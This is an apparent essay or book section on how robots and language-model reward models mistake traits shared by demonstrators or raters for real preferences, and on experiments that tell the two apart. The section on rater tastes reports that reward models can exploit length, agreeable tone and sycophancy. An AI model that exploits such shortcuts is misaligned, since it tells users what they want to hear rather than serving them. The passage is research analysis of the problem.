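Filters that compare demonstrators with one another can do more damage. *Robotic Handling of Compliant Food Objects by Robust Learning from Demonstration* (2023) describes software that learns to grasp lettuce from a person who steers the robot remotely. The software keeps demonstrations that resemble many others, as well as those from situations too rare for comparison, and discards the rest as errors of intention or execution. This makes sense if the unusual demonstrations are mistakes, but if most demonstrators share a quirk, the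 same rule discards demonstrations from people who don't have it.

Suppose that 90 of the mug's 100 demonstrators watched the video and ten didn't. The pauses of the 90 have a tenth of the free spread, those of the other ten have the full free spread, and both groups pause for the same time on average. The variance of the whole pool is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109 in free-movement units, and the formula gives the pause a weight of about 4.6. Without the ten who didn't watch, the weight would be 50. If a filter then drops the tenth of the recordings furthest from the average, it removes most of those ten, and the weight rises to about 56, which makes the pause look even more important than if the pool had never included them.

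Even a filter that identifies bad demonstrations can make a robot worse. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) planted a defect in simulated demonstrations by having the gripper release its object too early. Bedi then scored how well each filter found the defective demonstrations, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The filter with the highest score, 0.804, led to the worst robot, which succeeded in 13.3% of attempts. A filter that scored 0.638 led to a better robot.

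Another approach is to judge demonstrations by what happens when a robot uses them. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that may slip when a robot tries it. Trying the demonstrations on a robot can reveal a bad grip no matter how many people used it, but is less likely to reveal the pause, because the pause does no harm.

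### Tastes that raters share

Language models also learn from groups of people with something in common. Developers ask people which of two answers to a question they prefer, then train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model can then score new answers, much as reward weights let a robot score new movements. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists several features that reward models can exploit because they correlate with people's choices, including length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

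If half the raters liked long answers and half liked short ones, their tastes would cancel out, but a taste they all share doesn't. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. With 10,000 such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 61%. The developers would know to within about a percentage point how often these raters pick the longer answer, but not whether the extra length helps the raters.

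Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why more data of the same kind doesn't help. They assume that people's choices depend only on the substance of the answers, and that other features just accompany it. A model can still learn to rely on such a feature in two ways. Preferred answers may have more of it on average, or it may vary with the substance, so that the model gives it some of the weight that belongs to the substance. Both patterns exist in the population the examples come from, so they would remain even with unlimited examples.

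Checks for correlated votes can easily miss a taste that all the voters share. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, in which people compare AI models' answers. Allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt changed the uncertainty of the results by less than 0.1% in almost every case. This is reassuring about how precisely the votes measure these people's preferences. But if all the voters liked long answers, that preference would affect every prompt, so comparing prompts would not reveal it.

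Raters can share a taste they endorse or one they would rather not have, and their recorded choices don't show which it is. A rater may prefer a longer answer because it includes a worked example, and would stand by that choice if asked. Another may prefer an answer that agrees with a false statement in the question, a choice most people would disown once somebody pointed out the error. The same person may endorse a preference for headings in one setting and not in another, since headings help when skimming a screen but are useless when a phone reads the answer aloud.

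The proposed corrections depend on someone first telling shared quirks from real preferences. Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data, which are pairs of answers with the same substance that differ in a feature such as length. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so length doesn't predict which one wins. Ye and colleagues penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with a list of unwanted features. If length is one of the features being corrected, either method could also weaken a preference for detail that users really have.

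### When a learner outperforms its teachers

Because people's independent errors cancel out, a learner that imitates a group can sometimes do better than everyone in it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games between players below a certain rating. They gave the models neither the rules nor any information about the players' strength. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500.

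The chess models outplayed the players they learned from only when they nearly always chose the move they assigned the highest probability. If a model instead picks each move as often as people do, it plays like an average of those players, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such an average can't beat the best of them. Playing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder gets many votes. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, voting raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

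A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players are too alike. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups did, so a vote has less to correct. This fits the formula, but the two successful models also reached only about 1500, which may have been close to the limit for a model of this size that learns only from written moves.

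Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional facts and created simulated experts who each knew a random share of them and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on 100 experts who were right only 20% of the time answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because the experts' errors were independent. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. If those 80 had shared one misconception, the model would have learned it instead.

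Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform them if people write mostly about what they know, because better-informed people then supply more of the examples on each subject. In the mug task, people who know the pause is unnecessary would have to record more of the demonstrations, but the pool has no such people.

Voting can still help when votes are highly correlated, depending on when people agree. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group that copies a single common vote in some cases and votes independently in the rest. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and copy a common vote in 30% of cases, the correlation is 0.3. In the other 70% of cases the majority is right about 98% of the time, so the group is right in about 87% of all cases. The group's effective number is about three, but a majority of three independent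 people would be right only 65% of the time. In the cases where everybody copies, however, the group is right only 60% of the time, no matter how many people are added, and the mug's demonstrators copied the pause every time.

A robot experiment by the Maniformer team may show both effects. The team trained four versions of a robot model on 100 demonstrations each, with detours and pauses in 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them. Between the 0% and 80% versions, the average path of the demonstrators' wrists grew by 21.5 centimetres and the robot's by 19.4, so the robot reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. It reproduced only 45% of the extra jerkiness. Perhaps the jerks came at different moments in each demonstration and averaged out, while the detours were similar enough for the robot to learn them, but the team didn't test this explanation. The number of slowdowns longer than 0.3 seconds didn't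 rise steadily with the share of flawed demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that robots copy pauses.

### What to do about the pause

In the mug example, the spread of the pause is a tenth of its free spread, so its variance is 1% of its free variance. If people who have never seen the video pause however they like, the correlation within the pool is 0.99, and a hundred demonstrators provide as much information as 1.01 independent ones.

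The correlation also inflates the weight. The software measures only (1 − r) of the variance among people in general, so the weight comes out 1/(1 − r) times too large. With r at 0.99, that factor is 100, which turns a weight of 0.5 into the 50 in the earlier table. Under the more careful formula, the weight should be 0 but comes out at 49.5.

An engineer can make this correction only after learning about the video from outside the recordings. Cleaning the data wouldn't help much. The *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes checks on robot demonstrations that distinguish purposeful pauses from idle time, but people who copy a pause make it deliberately, even if they can't say what it is for.

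Once the engineer knows about the video, the pause should get a weight of 10, the same as a habit of unknown origin. The weight isn't zero because the person in the video may have been waiting for the coffee to stop sloshing. Suppose the pause lasts one second and the robot serves 300 mugs a day, so pausing takes five minutes a day. Suppose also that, if the pause matters, skipping it would spill one mug in a hundred, and each spill takes ten minutes to clean up. With a probability of 0.2 that the pause matters, skipping it would add an expected six minutes of cleaning a day. The robot should keep the pause for now, but the difference is only a minute a day, so it would be worth serving some mugs without the pause to see what happens.

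## Tests that separate importance from mere regularity

Serving some mugs without the pause for a single day would be enough to test whether it matters. If the pause matters, skipping it spills one mug in a hundred, so serving 300 mugs without it gives a 95% chance of at least one spill. If nothing spills, the probability that the pause matters falls from 0.2 to about 0.01. The test takes only about a minute of extra work.

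To test whether a consistent feature such as a pause is important, the experimenter has to change whatever might be keeping it constant while the demonstrators' aims stay the same. The experimenter then checks whether the feature survives the change and, if it doesn't, whether anyone minds. More recordings of people pausing under the same conditions can't provide this evidence.

| | People mind losing the feature | People don't mind |
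|---|---|---|
| It survives the change | It is probably important | Something else is keeping it constant |
| It disappears | The cause was arbitrary, but people rely on the result | It is probably incidental |

Checking only whether a habit persists across towns can mislead. The direction of the mug's handle differs between towns, but guests in each town rely on it.

### Raising the price and blocking the route

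An experimenter can apply outcome devaluation to a single feature. To test whether the woman steers wide of the vase to protect it, the experimenter replaces it with an unbreakable one, tells her so, and records her again. If her distance drops from 30 centimetres to 10, she was protecting the vase. If it stays near 30, she isn't keeping that distance now to protect the vase, although she could have another reason, such as using a wall on the other side as a guide.

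The experimenter can also keep the real vase and make the distance costly. The narrow table does this, because she can keep her usual distance only by tipping the mug. Suppose tilt has a weight of 50, the offset has an unknown weight w, and she has to divide one unit of error between them. The share s that minimises her total penalty is

s = w / (50 + w), which gives w = 50 × s / (1 − s)

If half of the error goes to tilt, w is 50, and if only 2% does, w is about 1. The robot was trying to infer this weight from her consistency, but here we infer it from what she gives up.

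A strong habit can pass this test. Her hands may follow the old route and tip the mug before she has thought about it, and the formula would then give a high value for how much she cares. The experimenter should therefore disturb the cue as well, as in the cinema experiment, where people had to eat popcorn with their other hand. Here, she could be asked to steer with her other hand or start from the opposite end of the table. If the distance shrinks while the vase and what she gives up by avoiding it stay the same, habit was maintaining the distance. But using an unfamiliar hand also makes people clumsy, which is a good reason to leave more room. She therefore needs some practice first, but not so much that she forms a new habit.

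Another test is to block the wide route with a screen for a week and then remove the screen, much as the Underground strike temporarily blocked commuters' usual routes. If she keeps to the narrower route afterwards, she probably never valued the wide one. If she goes back, she may prefer the wide route or may have slipped into her old routine, so going back is much weaker evidence than staying with the narrower route.

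Switches can also be rare. If 5% of people would switch, a group of ten has about a 60% chance of including nobody who would, and it takes 59 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The week with the screen is still informative, because the experimenter can count broken vases and complaints while everyone is using the narrow route.

### Swapping the tool and the people

To test whether the mug's speed matters to people, engineers can give the same people a controller with a speed dial. If their speeds spread out, the old controller had kept them constant. If everyone stays near the old speed, they may like it, be used to it, or have left the dial where they found it. Starting the dial at a different speed for each person helps, because someone who cares about the speed will turn it to the same place from any starting point.

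To test the handle and the pause, engineers can recruit people from another community who haven't seen the training video. They can pair hosts from each community with guests from the other, as researchers pair strangers in cooperative games such as Hanabi. The test fails if both communities share the custom or if the newcomers want something different. For example, people who usually drink from cups with lids may let the mug tilt, and tilt would then look like a local custom.

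Engineers can combine these swaps in one crossed design. Suppose Ana, who steers wide, and Ben come from the original community, while Carla and Dev come from a town with the opposite handle custom, where nobody has seen the video. Each carries the mug ten times with the old controller and ten times with the new one. In the invented numbers below, only speed depends on the controller, so the other columns combine results from both controllers.

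| | Tilt | Side offset | Speed with old controller | Speed with new controller | Handle faces the drinker | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2° | 30 cm | 20 cm/s | 31 cm/s | Always | 1.0 s |
| Ben | 2° | 14 cm | 20 cm/s | 24 cm/s | Always | 1.0 s |
| Carla | 2° | 21 cm | 20 cm/s | 35 cm/s | Never | 0.1 s |
| Dev | 2° | 11 cm | 20 cm/s | 27 cm/s | Never | 0.2 s |

Speed is identical with the old controller and different for everyone with the new one, so the old controller was determining it. The offset depends on the person and not on the controller or the community, which suggests a personal habit or taste. The unbreakable vase can help distinguish the habit from the taste.

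The handle and the pause both differ between communities, so the engineers can't use the table to tell whether each is a convention or a shared quirk. They have to change each one and see whether guests react. Suppose they serve 20 guests with the handle on the unexpected side, and 17 reach for the wrong place. They serve another 20 without the usual pause, and nobody reacts. In that case, the handle is a convention that people rely on, and the pause is a quirk.

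Tilt is the same in all eight combinations of person and controller. That could still be due to something all four people share, so the engineers also tip a full mug by ten degrees and see whether the coffee spills.

Four people are too few for a firm conclusion about communities. If two of the four paused for personal reasons, the chance that both came from the same community would be one in three. With five people from each community, and five of the ten pausing, the chance that all five came from the same one would be 2 in 252, or less than 1%.

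### Moving the vase instead of the arm

People can also change the scene while the robot's movement stays the same. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that ordinary corrections are ambiguous. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes posture, and the person could have wanted any of these changes. If the robot instead replays its original movement while the person slides the laptop away, only the laptop's position can explain the edit.

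Ngui and colleagues' software learns from short sequences that run from a bad situation to an acceptable one, such as the arm moving from over the laptop to well clear of it. A neural network learns a cost that falls along each sequence. The researchers compared four models on a scene in which a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop needed avoiding. When the sequences came from moving the arm, no model learned that the laptop was what mattered. All four gave a high cost to the area where the laptop and the cup had both been.

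When the sequences came from moving the laptop, a model called Relational learned a cost close to the correct one. It describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the hand right. Two models that had to learn such relations assigned a high cost to too wide an area, and an older model couldn't connect the cost to the laptop at all. A scene edit therefore helps only if the software represents the scene in a suitable way. The researchers also made all the sequences themselves, so it isn't clear how well other people would make them.

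For the vase, the robot could replay Ana's recording in a virtual scene while she slides the vase towards the path until it seems too close. If that happens at 12 centimetres, she has been leaving 18 centimetres more than she needs. Her steering habit is unlikely to affect the result because she isn't steering. Ngui and colleagues similarly suggest using edits at the boundary of what a person accepts to measure how much a preference is worth, but they leave this for future work. Repositioning objects can't reveal a preference about speed or the pause, because those are part of the robot's movement. For those, people still have to correct the robot or answer a question.

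### Asking, and offering a choice

The simplest test is to ask whether a feature matters. Merker and colleagues propose that their robot, which requests help with features that vary, ask this before collecting more demonstrations. The same question would work for features that never vary.

The robot should name the feature it is having trouble with, because study participants who only watched it perform often misidentified that feature. However, only five of the twelve participants preferred to be told the feature. Five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred a request with no guidance.

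Asking people why they do something is less reliable. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people notice habit causing their behaviour less often than planning, because planning often takes conscious attention and habit can work without it. It leaves this possibility for future research to test. People may also flatter themselves. *Self-Other Differences in Perceiving Why People Eat What They Eat* found that people believe they have better reasons for their own eating than others have for theirs. A better question for Ana is "Would you mind if the robot passed at 15 centimetres?", since she can answer it without knowing what caused her habit.

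She can answer more easily still if she sees both options. The robot performs the task twice, changing one feature, and she picks the version she prefers. Under the noisily rational model, the probability that she picks her usual version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·w·d²))

where d is the size of the change in units of the free spread. With b equal to 1, a weight of 50 and a change of 0.3, P is about 0.99. With a weight of 0, it is 0.5. If she picks the usual version five times out of five, the probability that the feature matters rises from 0.2 to 0.88. If she picks the other version even once in the five, it falls to about 0.08.

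Asking demonstrators to make five choices can show whether a feature matters to them, even when a thousand recordings couldn't. For example, they had no way to change the mug's speed, but the robot can show them two speeds, in a simulation if necessary, and ask which they prefer.

Changing only one feature is difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses a similar method for language models, in which software makes pairs of answers by improving or worsening one relevant attribute and leaving the others alone. The method's mathematical justification assumes that changing a relevant attribute doesn't alter the irrelevant ones. This assumption often fails for a robot arm, because passing closer to the vase also shortens the path. Ana may prefer the closer version just because it is quicker, unless the robot slows down slightly so that both versions take the same time.

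People may also choose whatever looks familiar. Everyone who watched the training video may prefer the usual pause because a mug set down without it seems slightly abrupt. The experimenter can ask how much they would give up to keep the pause, or offer the choice again after they have gone a week without it.

### A language model's opinion

A language model can judge a long list of features before any person has to. Merker and colleagues filtered features with one that was instructed to answer no in unclear cases.

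Suppose such a model flags 90% of the features that matter and 30% of those that don't. Being flagged then raises the probability that a feature matters from 0.2 to 0.43, and not being flagged lowers it to 0.03. These estimates are useful for deciding which features to test first.

The benefit largely disappears if the model's mistakes match those of the demonstrators. This can happen because a model learns from what people write, and people who follow a custom often write as though everyone should. Suppose the model labels as important 80% of the unimportant features that custom keeps constant. That label then raises the probability that a feature is important only from 0.2 to 0.22. The model is like one more demonstrator, and its agreement with the others is weak evidence for the same reason that their agreement with each other is.

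The model may also answer yes because of a general belief that robots should keep away from vases, which doesn't settle whether 30 centimetres is better than 15. The instruction to answer no in unclear cases risks missing the importance of practices like cassava processing, where skipping a step causes harm that is far from obvious. Asking the model which communities do things differently may be more useful than asking what is typical, because its answer could show engineers where to recruit.

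### Relations that hold in every setting

When nobody can arrange a new experiment but recordings already exist from several settings, software can look for relationships that hold in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure.

The software needs a target to explain, such as how much coffee is still in the mug on arrival. For every possible set of features, it tests whether one equation based on that set predicts the target equally well in every setting. It then keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. If the tests have a 5% error rate and the method's assumptions hold, the probability that the final list contains a feature that isn't a direct cause is at most 5%. One assumption is that changing the setting doesn't directly affect the target, as it would if one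 café used leaky mugs.

With only one setting, the procedure identifies nothing, because the empty set passes too. More varied settings can identify more causes. But a feature that never changes can't be identified as a cause, because the equation fits equally well with or without it. The procedure therefore leaves open whether a perfectly constant pause matters, or the tilt of a mug that everybody kept level. This is more cautious than the variance rule, which would give both an enormous weight.

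*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) extends the idea to neural networks, which have to find their own features. One of its examples is a network that learns to recognise cows in photographs and then fails when the cows are on a beach. The method trains a network to minimise

Σ [error in setting e + λ × (slope in setting e)²]

The sum runs over the settings. The slope measures how quickly the error in a setting would change if all the network's predictions became slightly stronger or weaker, and it is zero when their strength already suits that setting. λ sets how much a nonzero slope counts relative to accuracy. A clue that is right 70% of the time in one setting and 90% in another warrants different confidence in each, so a network that relies on it is penalized.

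Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested the method on text classification, using three collections of text and three kinds of misleading clue that varied in strength between two settings. When they reversed the clue in a final test, the method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. When the clue still worked, the method did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse than ordinary training because it ignored something that usually helps.

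These results depend on the clue's strength changing between the two settings. A clue that is right 80% of the time in both warrants the same confidence in both, so the penalty does not push the network to drop it.

There also have to be enough settings, and they have to differ enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simple linear case, that the number of settings must exceed the number of misleading features. By that count, the four features here (the offset, the speed, the handle and the pause) would require at least five settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives examples in which a common form of the method fails even with infinitely many settings.

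*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the cases it analyses, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of a measure of how much the settings differ, so halving that difference quadruples the number of examples needed. The paper also constructs problems in which an exhaustive search would find the stable relationship but, under an assumption about how hard such searches are, no fast algorithm could.

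*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the method to reward learning by treating each demonstrator, or group of demonstrators, as a setting. One version penalises the squared difference between a demonstrator's average features and the averages the learned reward predicts. In a simulated grid where groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, ordinary learning overfitted to the demonstrations, while the penalised version learned a reward that accounted for the different routes. In simulations of walking robots, rewards learned with the penalty also led to better performance after the researchers changed physical properties such as body mass.

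This would help with Ana's offset. The four people in the crossed design average 30, 14, 21 and 11 centimetres, and no single preferred distance matches them all, so the penalty pushes the software to ignore distance. But suppose the software has recordings only from people who watched the video, who all pause for one second. A reward that values a one-second pause then matches every demonstrator and incurs no penalty. It also fits the recordings better than one that ignores the pause, so the software keeps it. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that whatever the experts have in common reflects the goal of the task, which is the variance rule applied to people instead of recordings.

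A reward model can similarly carry a shared taste into new settings. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on human preferences from one setting while making its internal representations of text from two settings hard to tell apart. In transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. But the test texts were machine translations of English Reddit posts, and the preferences came from the original Reddit users. The model got better at predicting those users' tastes in other languages, but the test did not measure whether Korean readers share them.

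### The book on top

Software can also weaken a misleading regularity by reselecting existing recordings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a robot that had to take a book off a shelf. The robot could pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone, but had to pull vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book didn't fall.

*CUPID* (2025), which introduced the experiment, gives the make-up of the 120 demonstrations.

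| Scene | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Both ways of pulling were equally common overall, but three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top. It succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts.

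The software, also called CUPID, analyzed the robot's successes and failures. For each demonstration, it estimated how the robot's average success would change if that demonstration counted slightly more in training. It traced the robot's actions back to the demonstrations that had made them more likely, and counted that influence as positive after a success and negative after a failure. Removing the most harmful demonstrations left a more balanced set, and a robot trained on it succeeded in 84% of attempts. If the two robots were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

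Methods that favour consistent demonstrations barely helped. The horizontal pulls varied less, so these methods kept them and preserved the imbalance. The method from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, which compares successful attempts with failed ones, seemed to attribute the failures to the book on top. That book was present when the robot failed, but the white background had triggered the wrong pull.

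Consistency misled the same methods in another of Agia's experiments, in which a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations people slid the bin, and in 40 they picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then secretly changed how the bin's weight was distributed, which made sliding unreliable, and the original robot failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and robots trained on its selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. The consistency-based methods scored the pick-up demonstrations lower because they varied more, and robots trained on those methods' selections kept sliding the bin.

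The bookshelf result depended on 20 counterexamples already in the data, in which the pull was vertical and the background was white. Removing 40 of the 60 horizontal pulls, for example, would leave equal numbers of horizontal and vertical pulls against white. Without those 20 counterexamples, every pull against white would be horizontal and every pull against dark would be vertical, so no selection from the remaining recordings could separate the effect of the background from that of the book on top.

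Reselection can therefore help with the pause in the mug demonstrations only if somebody in the pool didn't pause. Ten people who never saw the video would be enough to start with, if no filter has already removed them as unusual. If everybody paused, someone has to make new recordings.

### Cost, safety and changed minds

A real robot may log hundreds of features, too many to run every test on each. Sending random joystick commands shows which features the controller fixes, and designers can use a language model to choose an order for testing the rest. Asking people a question or having them choose between a few pairs of videos takes minutes, while recruiting a second community may take weeks. The slower tests make sense for features where a wrong weight would cause serious harm, or that the robot often has to trade against others.

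Some features are too dangerous to leave out just to test whether they matter. Researchers should test a shortened cassava recipe by measuring the cyanide in the food in a laboratory, not by waiting to see who falls ill. Before engineers give people a faster controller, they need to find out whether somebody limited the old one's speed to prevent injuries.

Substitutes make many tests safer. Extended reality places virtual objects and robots in front of the user. Ngui and colleagues recommend it partly because a virtual arm can pass over a laptop without damaging anything. They also let the user swap a full cup for an empty one to show which of the two matters.

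Replacing a hazardous object with a safe one can change the aim the experimenter meant to hold fixed. People who carry an empty mug have no reason to keep it level, so they may let it tilt, and a careless experimenter would conclude that tilt never mattered. People may also pass closer to a virtual vase because it can't break. Coloured water in a real mug avoids burns but still gives people a reason to keep the mug level.

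The test itself can also change what people want. Someone who has never thought about the pause may come up with a reason for it when a researcher asks, and then defend that reason. The researcher can reduce this problem by recording people before asking them anything and comparing them afterwards with a similar group that nobody asked.

A week with the screen in place could change Ana's mind too. If she no longer minds the arm passing at 12 centimetres, she may have learned that it is steadier than she thought, or she may have become used to a real risk. The experimenter can ask her how often she expects the arm to hit the vase at that distance and compare her answer with the actual rate. If she is about right, the robot should follow her new preference. If she now thinks the arm never slips and it does, the experimenter should show her the actual rate before she chooses again.
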